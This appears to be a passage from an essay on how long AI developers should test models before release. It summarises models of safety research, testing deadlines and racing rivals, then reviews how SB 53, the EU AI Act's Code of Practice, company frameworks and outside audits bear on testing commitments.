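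Meeting that minimum is not enough, because the developer also needs computing power to build the model. Gan proposes spending the first year entirely on safety research and then following the original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so development then needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can still be used for safety research. With this policy, the developer can keep both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed level. Whether any policy works between 57 and 69 percent remains open.

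At 69 percent, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent for full-speed development in the main scenario. Customers also lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. These figures are illustrative, because Gan bases the main inputs on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than on measurements.

Capability testing has the same problem, with the detection rate λ in place of research productivity. Suppose a company promises to decide within 4.1 months and to release the model only if the probability of danger is below 0.5 percent, even for a colleague who starts at 50 percent. If testing stays clean, the company can release the model and keep both promises only if λ is at least 1.3 a month, but λ is 1 in the running example. If testing would never expose 1 percent of dangerous models, no detection rate is high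 enough. The best committed plan meets its date only by allowing release at a 1.6 percent probability of danger under the highest prior. A company that won't accept this risk has to be prepared to withhold the model or restrict access to it when the date arrives.

### When a rival may release first

Gan treats the rival as a fixed deadline, whereas *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first version December 2025) models it as a second decision-maker. Two developers race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do all human mental work, and a catastrophe would hurt both equally. In simplified form, let V be the prize for deploying first, p the probability of catastrophe and D the loss to each developer. Going first is worth V − pD and coming second is worth −pD, so the advantage of going first is V, however large D is.

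The threat of catastrophe therefore doesn't deter either developer from going first. Under some conditions, both would deploy despite an expected loss. Tan calls these conditions the "suicide region" and shows that the region grows as D increases.

This result holds only if the probability of catastrophe is the same whoever goes first. If it is p for a careful developer and a higher p′ for its rival, the careful developer's advantage from going first is V + (p′ − p)D. D no longer cancels, so a larger D gives the careful developer more reason to hurry. This reasoning resembles Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally, and it is weak because every developer may believe it is the careful one.

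Tan also assumes that the second developer gets almost nothing. That may be true of a race to AGI, but not of ordinary releases, where several companies sell similar models, often launched within months of one another. Tan's model is therefore a better guide to the final stage of a race than to whether a company should test its next AI system for another month.

Tan's two remedies also apply to testing. Liability for a catastrophe raises H for the developer, which lengthens testing. Sharing the prize reduces what the developer loses by delaying, which lowers c. Tan argues that liability can deter even an existential catastrophe, although nobody could collect damages afterwards. That seems doubtful, since a developer that expects never to pay damages has little reason to fear them.

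### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. When a developer releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments.

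This law gives some force to a developer's written promises, including any about testing time. But it doesn't require a promise about testing time, and a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore abandon a testing date and explain why afterwards. That is still better than a private change of plan, because outsiders can compare the new version with the original.

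The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show compliance by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. A developer that has not yet reached that judgment can't stop testing and release the model. However, the developer sets the criteria for acceptable risk, and the Code has no rule for cases where informed people disagree about the prior probability that a model is dangerous.

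Developers may also keep their legal promises separate from their more ambitious ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and European requirements, while the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. It is unclear whether breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework would lead to a fine.

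Outside audits have a similar limit. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an independent review of whether it has followed its policy's main procedures. A reviewer can discover a missing report or a skipped approval. But the policy sets no end date for testing and no release probability, so the reviewer can't find that the company broke it by testing for too long or too briefly. An audit could help the company keep to a decision date if the company recorded the date before testing and the auditor reported every change to it.

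Governments could go further by limiting the pace of development itself. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI calls for developers and governments to act together on "pacing the frontier", but leaves concrete proposals to a later document. Such limits would probably work like Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap, setting the earliest date a company may go ahead but letting it test for as long as it likes.
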